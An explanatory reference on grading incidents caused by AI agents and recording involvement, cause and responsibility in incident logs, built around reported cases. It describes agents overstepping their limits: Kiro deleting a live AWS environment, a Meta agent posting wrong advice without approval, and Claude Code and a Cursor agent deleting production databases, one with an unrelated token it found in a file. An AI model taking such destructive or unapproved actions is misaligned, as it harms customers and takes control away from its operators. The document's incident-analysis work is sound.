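# Grading incidents caused by AI agents, and using incident logs to decide how much autonomy agents get

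## What are severity levels, and what changes when an agent is involved?

Incident management is the set of routines a company that runs software follows when something breaks. Engineers take turns being on call, which means answering a pager (now usually a phone app) at any hour during their shift. Monitoring software sends an alert when, say, too many customer requests fail. The engineer on call finds out what is wrong, brings in help, restores the service and afterwards writes an account of what happened. Companies now apply the same routines to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a cloud account. If an agent deletes a database or publishes private data, the company must decide how serious the event was and what to record, as it would after a human error. It must also decide what the agent may do from then on.

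For its article *What happens when the pager goes off?*, Increment magazine asked more than thirty technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Netflix, how they respond to incidents. Their incident processes were similar, and in some cases close to identical, even though their everyday engineering practices had little in common.

What counts as an incident is partly a matter of judgement. GitLab's *Incident Management*, a page in the code-hosting company's public handbook, covers any anomalous condition that causes or may lead to an outage or degraded service and that needs a person to step in. The words "may lead to" include near misses, events that did little harm but could credibly have done a lot. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book on reliability engineering, gives a more mechanical guideline. An event is an incident if the repair needs a second team, if customers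 can see the outage, or if an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it. Google's engineers prefer to declare incidents early, because closing a false alarm takes less effort than organising a response hours into a real one.

Once someone declares an incident, people take fixed roles. *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, describes Google's version, which borrows from the system that US emergency services use for wildfires and earthquakes. An incident commander coordinates, an operations lead does the repair, and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. An invented story in Google's chapter shows why the roles are strict. Most of a company's data centres have failed, and an engineer who wants to help deploys a small change to the remaining servers without telling the person in charge. The servers restart with the change and then fail too. An agent with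 the same access could do the same thing.

### Severity levels

A severity level, or Sev, is a grade on a company's incident scale, where lower numbers mean worse incidents. Its main use is to settle the response in advance, so that people don't have to argue about it during an incident. *Severity Levels*, by the on-call software company PagerDuty, defines five. A SEV-1 brings in an incident commander and calls for a public notice, a SEV-3 sends an urgent page to the team that owns the service, and a SEV-5 is a ticket in a queue. The grade also affects what responders may do, since PagerDuty says they may take riskier steps to end a more severe incident.

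At GitLab, a level 1 or level 2 incident automatically pages the on-call engineer, blocks new code releases while it lasts, and requires a review afterwards. A level 1 incident also brings in the heads of infrastructure, who keep the chief technology officer's channel up to date. Incidents at levels 3 and 4 can normally wait for working hours.

Responders have to grade an incident before they know all the facts. PagerDuty tells them to choose the higher level if they are unsure between two, and to leave any debate for the review. GitLab lets responders change the grade as they learn more, but not lower it because the damage has been repaired, since the grade records the incident's worst impact. Facebook also graded incidents by their worst impact and never lowered a level to reflect progress on the fix, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a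 study of its data centres. If repairs lowered the grade, every closed incident would drift towards the bottom of the scale, and the log would be useless for comparing incidents.

The examples in the rest of this reference use an illustrative four-level scale. Its definitions resemble those in the published guides, and its responses mostly follow GitLab's.

| Level | Definition | Response |
|---|---|---|
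| Sev1 | Most customers lose a core function, or the company permanently loses or exposes customer data | Wake the on-call engineer and senior leaders; tell customers; review required |
| Sev2 | A core function fails for at least 5% of customers | Wake the on-call engineer; tell the customers affected; review required |
| Sev3 | Limited harm, with quick recovery or a workaround | Repair in working hours; review optional |
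| Sev4 | No effect on customers | Open a ticket |

The 5% threshold follows PagerDuty's advice to define severity levels by numbers, usually a percentage of users or accounts. Classifying an incident still takes judgement. If checkout fails for 3% of customers and they have no workaround, the incident falls between Sev2 and Sev3, so under PagerDuty's rule it starts as a Sev2. More elaborate scoring can also lead to arithmetic mistakes. *Incident Assessment & Severity*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Checkly, proposes scoring an incident from 1 to 3 on five dimensions and adding up the points, with 12 or more making a Sev1. Its worked example, a checkout that fails in one browser, gets scores of 1, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The guide gives the total as 12 and calls the incident a Sev1, but the scores add up to 11, which is a Sev2 in its own table.

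Severity scales also differ between companies, so a label like "Sev 1" means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. Atlassian's *Understanding incident severity levels* describes the software company's own three-level scale and common versions with four and five levels. Across these scales, a "SEV 3" ranges from a minor inconvenience to something that could soon become a major incident. A label's meaning can also change within one company. In the 2019 study, Facebook's scale had three levels, with SEV1 at the top. An employee of Meta, as the company is now called, later followed an AI agent's flawed advice and exposed internal data. Meta graded the event a Sev 1, which ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes as the company's second-highest grade.

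Most incidents are low in severity. In Facebook's network in 2017, about 85% of the incidents involving rack switches (the devices that connect a rack of servers to the network) were SEV3, about 10% were SEV2 and 5% were SEV1. A team's incident log, its collection of incident records, is therefore likely to hold far more minor incidents than severe ones.

### Severity and priority

Severity measures impact, while priority measures how soon someone should fix the problem. The two usually match, but Atlassian gives two examples where they differ. A typo in a company's homepage headline has low severity because it doesn't stop anyone from using the site, but the company may want it fixed within the hour. An app crash is severe for the users it affects, but if it affects only 0.05% of them, other work may come first. Atlassian mainly uses priority to guide its own work because priority is more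 actionable.

Agents widen the gap between how severe an incident is and how urgent its repair is. Suppose an agent deletes a test database that nobody was using. No customer notices, so the incident is a Sev4 on the illustrative scale. The team then finds that the key the agent used also opens the database with the customers' orders. The incident is still a Sev4, but replacing that key is the most urgent job of the day, and a team that sorts its repairs by severity alone would leave it until next week.

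### The blameless review

After a serious incident, the team writes a review, often called a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines it as a written record of the incident, its impact, what people did to end it, its root causes and the follow-up work to prevent a repeat. Google's teams agree beforehand on what triggers one. Common triggers are visible downtime beyond a threshold, data loss of any kind, an emergency intervention such as undoing a release, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person found the problem before any alert did.

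The review is blameless, a convention that Google traces to health care and avionics. The writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they look for why that information was wrong or incomplete. They do this because people who fear punishment stop reporting problems. Google has even rewarded candour. In 2014 an engineer told a company-wide meeting how a release he had pushed took down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it, and colleagues gave him two bonuses for his handling of it. @Scale's *Meta's SEV Culture*, a conference talk by Meta's engineers, is based on the idea that the more incidents they have, the more reliable they are. This makes sense as a claim about reporting, but it isn't literally true, since a company could always cause more outages.

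Blamelessness applies only partly to agents. The people who wrote the agent's instructions, lent it a login or approved its plan have as much reason to keep quiet as anyone else, and they need the same protection. Google justifies the convention partly on the ground that one cannot "fix" people, only the systems around them, but a team can replace an agent's model, rewrite its instructions or cut its access the same afternoon. A frank description of what the agent did wrong is therefore useful, and it doesn't put anyone's career at risk.

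### Agents, permissions and blast radius

Most current agents are built on a language model, which produces text. Software around the model treats some of that text as commands, runs them and returns the results to the model, which produces the next command. The cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it. What an agent can affect therefore depends on the tools the software offers and the permissions of the accounts behind those tools.

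Permissions are the rules about what an account may do. A credential is the password, key or token a program uses to show that it is acting for that account. An agent can get credentials in two main ways. It can run inside a person's session and inherit whatever that person is logged in to, which takes no effort to set up. Or the company can give it its own identity with only the access its task needs. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google's reliability engineers run agents on live systems, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues insist on the second, with access granted on demand, because an agent with a developer's standing credentials could bring down global infrastructure after one errant prompt.

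An action's blast radius is the set of systems, data and people it can affect. The agent's task does not limit it. If an agent is assigned to correct a spelling mistake on a web page, but its key can also delete the page's database, the database is within the blast radius. Barriers shrink the blast radius. A barrier is a safeguard that prevents an action or limits its harm, such as a credential with narrow scope, a review or a tested backup. Timing also affects an action's risk. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of taking a group of servers out of service, which is low-risk on a quiet day but dangerous at a regional traffic peak.

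How much an agent may do without a person's approval, for a given kind of task in a given environment, is its autonomy level. There are four main degrees of freedom:

- The agent suggests, and a person carries out the suggestion or ignores it.
- The agent acts after a person approves.
- The agent acts on its own, within limits that automatic checks enforce.
- The agent acts freely.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues use a similar scale, from L0, where people do everything, to L4. Their L1, L2 and L3 match the first three degrees fairly well. An L4 agent plans and completes a multi-step repair, but it doesn't act freely because it can only use tools with built-in limits. One agent can also operate at two levels at once. Google's AI Operator responds to alerts and repairs minor incidents by itself, but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. Even an agent at the lowest degree can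 cause harm, as in the Meta case, where an employee carried out the agent's advice.

### Where ordinary grading strains

Severity scales developed around failures that people could watch getting worse. PagerDuty's SEV-3 includes problems likely to become a SEV-2 if nobody acts. The team that owns the service must make them its top priority and watch for escalation while it works. GitLab's engineers call in an incident manager if the cause and impact are still unclear after thirty minutes. An agent can run a long series of commands in that time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's failure can spread further and faster than a human operator's. They offer no measurement, but the claim is hard to dispute for an agent with broad access. Google's safeguards against this include rate limits, automatic cut-offs for runaway loops and a "red button" that lets an engineer pause every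 agent's actions at once.

Microsoft's template, *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, also provides a kill switch, and a read-only mode for less serious cases. But it puts triage, which allows up to fifteen minutes to choose a grade, before containment. That order looks wrong for an agent that is still running, because pausing it usually causes little disruption and responders can grade the incident afterward.

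An agent working under an employee's login creates another difficulty. GitLab's examples for its two highest severity levels include an outsider in control of a highly privileged account and suspected unauthorised access to sensitive systems, but neither describes this case. Every system the agent uses logs its actions as permitted actions by that employee, so a reviewer may be unable to tell which commands came from the person. This is one reason Papapanagiotou and colleagues want a complete, unalterable record that ties each action to a particular agent.

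Microsoft's template builds misused access into its severity scale. The top grade, P0, is for an agent that has harmed people or systems, and P1 is for one that bypassed a policy and could do harm if nobody stops it. This gets such events noticed, but it makes a single grade represent both harm and misused access. Since P0 has no minimum amount of harm, an agent that damaged one unimportant file would outrank an agent that had defeated its safeguards and not yet broken anything.

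Incidents are hardest to grade when nothing appears to fail. GitLab counts its service as degraded when response times or error rates stay past a set limit for five minutes. Suppose an agent updating a shop's catalogue writes the wrong price on 4,000 products. The incident would not meet GitLab's definition if every page still loaded quickly and every payment went through. Nobl9 (2026), which sells reliability software and so has an interest in the claim, makes the same point about features built on language models, which can return a wrong answer without any error. The problem is older than agents. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on safety engineering for major outages in which no single component fails. Agents add to the problem because their ordinary work is producing plausible content and changing records.

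Google's reliability engineers partly cover this gap with a tool that groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media into possible outages. For many outages, it has been the main way teams learned of the problem. But complaints take time to arrive, and only some of the people affected complain. In the shop, the team would learn of the wrong prices from a customer or an accountant, perhaps days later, and it would not know whether 5% of customers were affected until someone had checked the orders.

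## When did an agent cause an incident?

The shop's agent entered the wrong prices itself. It could also have caused the same 4,000 errors by telling an employee to apply the wrong discount, or by writing a pricing script that an employee approved and released. In either case, a person would have had a chance to catch the mistake before it reached customers.

An incident is agent-involved if an agent's action, advice or code is part of the chain of causes. It meets the narrower test of being AI-caused if it would not have happened without the agent's contribution. If an engineer has already decided to run a faulty command and has an agent type it for her, the incident is agent-involved but not AI-caused, because it would have happened anyway. Neither term assigns blame.

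An agent's actions, advice and code leave different evidence. When an agent acts, the system log records the command, though perhaps under an employee's name. When a person runs a damaging command on an agent's advice, the log correctly names the person, and only a chat or forum post shows the agent's part. Code usually carries the name of whoever submitted it, and it may fail weeks after release. A team that searches only its system logs will therefore tend to find incidents caused by an agent's actions but miss those caused by its advice.

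### Action: the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, failed in one AWS region in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources, four people familiar with the matter, said Kiro had determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live set-up that the service ran on, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A senior AWS employee also told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*.

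Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault was in a role, a set of permissions that a user or program can take on, and Amazon said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said no customer had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second such event at AWS "entirely false". The company told reporters that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

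None of this denies that Kiro deleted the environment. Engadget reports that Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", which concedes that they were. "Coincidence" would be the right word if Kiro had been open on the engineer's screen and made no difference to the outcome, but Kiro chose the deletion and carried it out.

Both accounts come from people with something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription and has set a goal of 80% weekly use among its own staff. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and some may have resented that goal. The instruction the engineer gave Kiro would help establish what the agent contributed to the incident, but Amazon has not published it.

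### Advice: the data exposure at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. The answer was wrong. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a second employee acted on the advice, and that for nearly two hours employees without authorisation could reach systems holding sensitive company and user data. ITPro reports that the exposure lasted over two hours. Meta graded the incident Sev 1 and said that no user data was mishandled.

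Meta argued that the agent had changed nothing. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) reproduces much of The Verge's report, in which a spokesperson said the agent had only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. The post carried a notice that it came from a bot, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. The spokesperson added that the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". The Verge countered that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it.

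The defence leaves out the forum post. Posting through a tool is an action, and only the engineer who had asked for the analysis should have seen the reply. The incident therefore combines bad advice with an unapproved action. It isn't clear how much the posting mattered. If the reply had stayed private, the engineer might have spotted the error, or might have pasted the reply into the forum unchanged.

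Nik Kairinos told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. His company sells AI safety products, so he has an interest in saying this, but he is right. An agent with no access to a database can still affect it if someone who reads the agent's output has that access, and a team should account for this when estimating blast radius.

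### Code and mixed causes: Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the worst, a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and product prices. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon attributed it to an erroneous code deployment. An obvious suspicion was that an AI tool had written the code.

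An internal note that Amazon prepared for a meeting on 10 March seemed to support this. The note, which the Financial Times obtained, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (Fortune, 2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. CNBC also reported the deletion, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026).

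In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", and said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.

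The note and the rebuttal contradict each other less than the coverage suggests, because they cover different periods. Roytburg reports that the pattern in the note went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's count of one applies to outages within a single week. The phrase "Gen-AI assisted changes" is also loose. It could mean code an AI tool wrote, a change an agent made directly, or a change an engineer made on an AI tool's advice. As Amazon describes it, the incident involved no AI-written code but would still fit the phrase.

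The public evidence fits two explanations for the deletion. It could be innocent, since drafts often list suspected factors that a closer look rules out, and a factor with little evidence should not be presented to engineers as a finding. It could also be an attempt to keep an embarrassing phrase out of a document that might leak.

Amazon does not explain how it established that none of the code involved was AI-written. The claim is hard for outsiders to check, and may be hard for Amazon to check too. An engineer can accept ten lines from an AI tool, rewrite four of them and submit the result under her own name. Unless the company records where code came from as people write it, a reviewer months later can rely only on the engineer's memory.

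This dispute includes no confirmed case of AI-written code causing an outage. David Loker, an executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about a near miss that comes closer. An AI assistant had produced code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review and would have crashed the live database if the company had released it. The story is plausible, but it also serves CodeRabbit's interests, because the company sells protection against this kind of error.

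### Would it have happened without the agent?

Amazon described the Cost Explorer outage as "user error, not AI error." One way to test that claim is to ask whether the outage would have happened without the agent. The answer depends on what replaces the agent, and the fairest comparison is usually the same person doing the same task by hand on the same day.

Amazon and Meta both answered an easier question, whether the incident *could* have happened without an agent. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the Cost Explorer environment, and a colleague could have posted the same bad advice at Meta. But this shows only that people can make such mistakes, not that a person would have made one on that occasion. Whether agents make these mistakes more often than people do is a separate question about rates, which can't be answered from a single incident.

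Whether Kiro caused the Cost Explorer outage depends on who chose the deletion. If the engineers gave Kiro a problem and Kiro chose to solve it by deleting a live environment, the outage probably would not have happened without Kiro, since few engineers would choose that fix for a service in use. The Financial Times's account supports this version. If an engineer told Kiro to rebuild the environment, Kiro only carried out a bad order, and the same order typed by hand would have had the same result.

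Without the agent, the forum question at Meta would have waited for a colleague. A colleague might have given the same wrong answer, but the reports contain no evidence that one was about to, so the exposure was probably AI-caused. A narrower comparison is with an agent that gave the same answer but waited for approval to post it, and in that case it is uncertain whether the exposure would still have happened.

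Of the three incidents, the retail one has the weakest case for an agent as the cause. Without the AI tool, the engineer might have opened the same outdated wiki and made the same mistake. But Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the tool added a step of its own, and an engineer reading the page might have noticed its date or asked someone. On the published facts, the incident was certainly AI-involved and may or may not have been AI-caused, so those facts don't support Amazon's phrase "unrelated to AI". It is also unclear whether the tool was an agent. Amazon's post calls it an "AI tool", but Roytburg quotes the company as calling it an "agent". A tool that only answers questions would not be an agent.

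### Which change would have prevented it?

The control question is what the team could have changed beforehand to stop the incident. It usually has several right answers. A role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion of the Cost Explorer environment. A second engineer reviewing the plan would probably have stopped it, and a rule that Kiro must ask before deleting anything might have too. Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times's finding that AWS's AI tools had previously worked with operator-level permissions and without such a review.

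The newspaper and Amazon could both be right, because the newspaper described what set off the outage, Kiro's deletion, while Amazon described the missing barrier, a properly limited role. The outage needed both the deletion and the overly broad role. A properly limited role would have stopped the deletion, and a harmless command would have done no damage even under the broad one. The phrase "user error, not AI error" is therefore wrong to rule out the agent's error as a cause.

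Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, makes a similar complaint about both of Amazon's rebuttals. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, argues that Amazon credits AI when the work goes well and blames engineers for poor supervision when it doesn't. His tone is mocking, and his theory that Amazon is frightened of the story is speculation. But he also says he doesn't think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages are unusual, and he objects only to Amazon's refusal to say its tool contributed.

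The engineer Alexey Grigorev accepted both descriptions. He was using Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to update a website when it erased the live site and a database holding years of course data. Nolan traces the error to a small set-up mistake Grigorev made on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent", and that letting it both make and execute the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

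A team that asks only the control question will trace every incident to a human, because a person could almost always have checked something and a permission could almost always have been narrower. Meta, for example, named one missing control in its statement, a more careful engineer. That is the least dependable control because it relies on somebody being careful every time. A limit on how much data one employee's change could expose would have reduced the harm whether or not anyone was careful. Requiring approval before the agent could post might also have prevented the incident, but the engineer could have approved the wrong answer.

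A team that asks only the counterfactual question may make the opposite mistake. It may conclude that the agent caused the incident and replace it, but leave the broad role in place for another tool or a tired engineer to use.

### Separate fields for involvement, cause and responsibility

An incident log should record involvement, cause and responsibility in separate fields. The involvement field records whether an agent acted, advised or wrote code, and responders can often fill it in on the first day. The cause field lists every factor without which the incident wouldn't have happened, and notes how sure the team is of each. The responsibility field names the people who owned the decisions and who now own the repairs. An agent can appear in the first two fields but not the third, because it can't answer for a decision or be trusted to see that a repair gets done.

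The table shows how the three cases might look. The responsibility entries are illustrative, since neither company has published who owned the repairs.

| Incident | Involvement | Cause | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Action: Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated the environment | Kiro's deletion (reported); an over-broad role (stated by Amazon) | The owner of the role; the manager who allowed agents to change live systems without review |
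| Meta, March 2026 | Advice, and an unapproved forum post | Wrong advice (confirmed); no check before an employee followed it (confirmed); the post (contribution uncertain) | The owner of the agent's posting rights; the owner of the exposed data |
| Amazon retail, one incident, March 2026 | Advice from an AI tool, possibly an agent | An outdated wiki; advice that the engineer did not verify; weak limits on the effect of one error (all stated by Amazon) | The owners of the wiki, the tool and the limits |

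If a log has only one field for cause, whether it records an event as caused by AI can depend on who fills it in. A log that followed Amazon's description would record the Cost Explorer outage as an access-control fault, and a later search for agent incidents would miss it. *Incident 1442* (2026), the AI Incident Database's public record of the outage, gives both sides in its written description. But the database's automatic classifier entered "AI" in the field for the entity that reports present as the main cause. The record also lists Cost Explorer as one of the AI systems implicated, although it is the billing tool that failed.

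Automatic entries about the Meta case have similar faults. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls the involvement of AI "clear and direct". An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. The entry also refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta had only compared its agent to OpenClaw, a separate open-source product. Public databases like these are useful for finding cases in which AI played some part, but they are poor evidence of how large that part was.

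Separate fields also make it easier for engineers to report AI involvement honestly. An engineer who writes "AI-assisted change" in a field called "cause" blames a product that senior managers want everyone to use, while the same words in an involvement field only describe how someone did the work. If Amazon's note had included an involvement field, its author could have entered "AI-assisted, contribution not yet known", and nobody would have needed to delete the phrase during the investigation.

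The involvement field needs an "unknown" option, especially for code. If responders can choose only "yes" or "no", they will tend to choose "no" when they find no sign of an agent, and AI-written code often carries no sign that an agent wrote it.

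## How is an incident graded by the harm it did?

An incident's actual impact is the harm it did. A team grades it the same way even if no agent was involved, because a customer who can't open a deleted invoice is harmed equally whether a person or an agent deleted it.

An invented case shows how the grading works. A company with 40,000 customers has a staging environment, a copy of its systems where engineers try out changes. An engineer asks an agent to delete some test records there. The agent uses a shared credential that also works on production, and it deletes live invoice records. For 35 minutes, 1,200 customers (3%) cannot see their invoices. Engineers restore the data from the previous night's backup, and staff retype the 14 records entered since then.

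### The dimensions of actual impact

The main dimensions of harm are the people affected, the duration, the data lost, corrupted or exposed, the money lost, and whether the harm can be undone. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, EU rules for financial firms use a similar list that also includes geographical spread and damage to reputation.

To count the people affected, a team has to decide whom to include. The same EU rules, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, count every client who could not use the service or who suffered in some other way, as well as third parties named as beneficiaries in the client's contract. The team needs the percentage of customers affected as well as the number, because an incident at a small company can affect every customer but only fifty people.

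Duration runs from when customers are first harmed until the harm ends. How long the agent took to act doesn't matter, since a deletion that takes a second can leave customers without a service for a day. Harm counts even before anyone notices it, so the 35 minutes in the invoice case include any time customers were harmed before the first alert.

When data is lost, the team counts the missing records and checks the age of the newest usable copy. The invoice backup was less than a day old, so it was missing only 14 records. Corrupted data can be harder to deal with, because a wrong record looks like a correct one and every new backup copies the error. If an agent enters the wrong price on 4,000 products, the correct prices may survive only in backups made before the update.

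Restoring a backup doesn't undo a data exposure, because the company can't take back what someone has already read. The team should establish which data was exposed, to whom and for how long, and whether the access logs show that anyone viewed it. Meta's statement that no user data was mishandled, for example, doesn't establish whether anyone saw the exposed data.

Financial harm includes refunds, lost sales, overtime and suppliers' fees. An EU regulation for digital infrastructure companies, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*, sets its financial threshold at a direct loss of €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 million therefore reaches the threshold at €100,000. A company could sensibly set the thresholds in its own scale the same way, since a loss that a large firm barely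 notices could close a small one.

People use "reversible" to mean either that the harm can be stopped or that it can be repaired. *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, calls a failure reversible if the damage stops once the team fixes the fault. Its example is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a discount. That harm stopped, but the airline still had to honour the discount. A team should therefore ask separately whether the harm has stopped and whether anyone has repaired it.

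### Combining the dimensions

The team usually grades each dimension separately and uses the most severe grade for the whole incident, because a low grade on one dimension doesn't reduce the harm on another. Averaging the grades would make a leak of medical records look less serious just because it lasted four minutes.

The EU's infrastructure regulation works similarly, but gives a yes or no instead of a level. An incident is "significant" if it meets any one of several criteria, such as the financial threshold. The rules for the financial sector are stricter about what counts. Under Advisera's *Article 8*, an incident is "major" only if it affected critical services and also met either one specified threshold or at least two of the others. This may suit a regulator that wants fewer reports, but a company that graded its own incidents this way could leave a serious leak until working hours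 because nothing else had gone wrong.

Grading an incident by its worst dimension also has a drawback. An incident just short of Sev2 on four dimensions gets the same Sev3 as one that barely reaches Sev3 on a single dimension. A team can deal with this by letting responders raise a grade by one level if they write down why.

The invoice case is a Sev3 on the illustrative scale. Seeing invoices is a core function for this company, but the incident affected only 3% of customers, below the 5% threshold for Sev2, and the service came back within 35 minutes. The company exposed no data, lost none permanently and paid only for some staff time. If 2,000 customers (5%) had been unable to see their invoices, the incident would have been a Sev2, even with the same quick recovery.

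A longer outage could also have made the incident a Sev2. The illustrative scale doesn't define "quick recovery", so suppose the team's limit is one hour. If the same 1,200 customers had waited three hours without a workaround, the incident would have been a Sev2 under PagerDuty's rule for doubtful cases.

The scale's Sev1 definition is too broad because it includes any permanent loss of customer data, however small. If staff had been unable to reconstruct even one invoice among the 14 retyped records, the company would have had to wake its senior leaders. Splunk's *Incident Severity Levels 1-5 Explained* recommends trying a draft scale on past incidents, which would probably expose a problem like this before the scale was used.

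### Two real deletions

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) explains how Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev's platform for online courses. Grigorev was using the agent to update another website that shared the platform's cloud set-up. He managed both sites with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems and lists what it has built in a state file. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

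On 26 February 2026, the state file, Terraform's list of the systems it manages, was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform started building duplicates of existing systems. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it without his noticing, so Terraform's list now described the live platform. The agent proposed a command that deletes everything on the list. Grigorev let it run because he thought it would remove only the duplicates.

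The command deleted the database, its automated snapshots (stored copies), the network and the servers. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* puts the DataTalks.Club community at more than 100,000 learners, but that isn't a count of the people using the platform that day.

According to Grigorev, AWS confirmed that it had received a request to delete everything, but its support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, Grigorev planned how to rebuild the course then running, but he expected the loss to be permanent for older courses. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

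PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment. Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. The agent used a token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, which it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database and the backups on the same volume.

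The newest backup that Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway disputes part of this account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes on Railway's behalf that the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the customer's own backups only looked unavailable. He says Railway recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data back. Crane had complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions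 made through its API. Dashboard deletions already had one.

Crane confirmed the recovery on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permissions, and an old route into Railway's system that lacked the delay. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that much of the earlier wait happened because a support engineer thought someone was already handling the request (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

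When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Reports often describe this as a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, but the full outage was shorter, because by then PocketOS had restored the old backup and its customers were "operational, with significant data gaps". The gaps lasted until Sunday.

| Dimension | Invoice case (invented) | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
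|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1,200 of 40,000 customers | Users of the course platform; number unknown | Rental companies and the people renting from them; number unknown |
| Duration | 35 minutes | About 24 hours | Friday to Sunday, including a shorter full outage |
| Data loss | 14 records, until staff retyped them | Two and a half years of data, until AWS restored it | Three months of data, until Railway recovered it |
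| Exposure | None | None reported | None reported |
| Money | Staff time | About 10% more for AWS; other costs unknown | Manual work by PocketOS and its customers; total unknown |
| Source of recovery | The company's own backup, plus retyping | A snapshot that AWS found | Railway's backups |
| Grade on the illustrative scale | Sev3 | Sev1 | Sev1 |

### Changing the grade as facts arrive

On the Saturday, PocketOS had two grounds for a Sev1. It appeared to have permanently lost customer data, and its customers had lost a core function. Sunday's recovery removed the first ground, but the incident is still a Sev1 because of the second.

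Public records aren't always updated after data is recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" in an AI-written summary, and doesn't mention the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, on DataTalks.Club, does record that AWS reportedly restored a snapshot. Someone counting permanent data losses from the two entries could include PocketOS by mistake.

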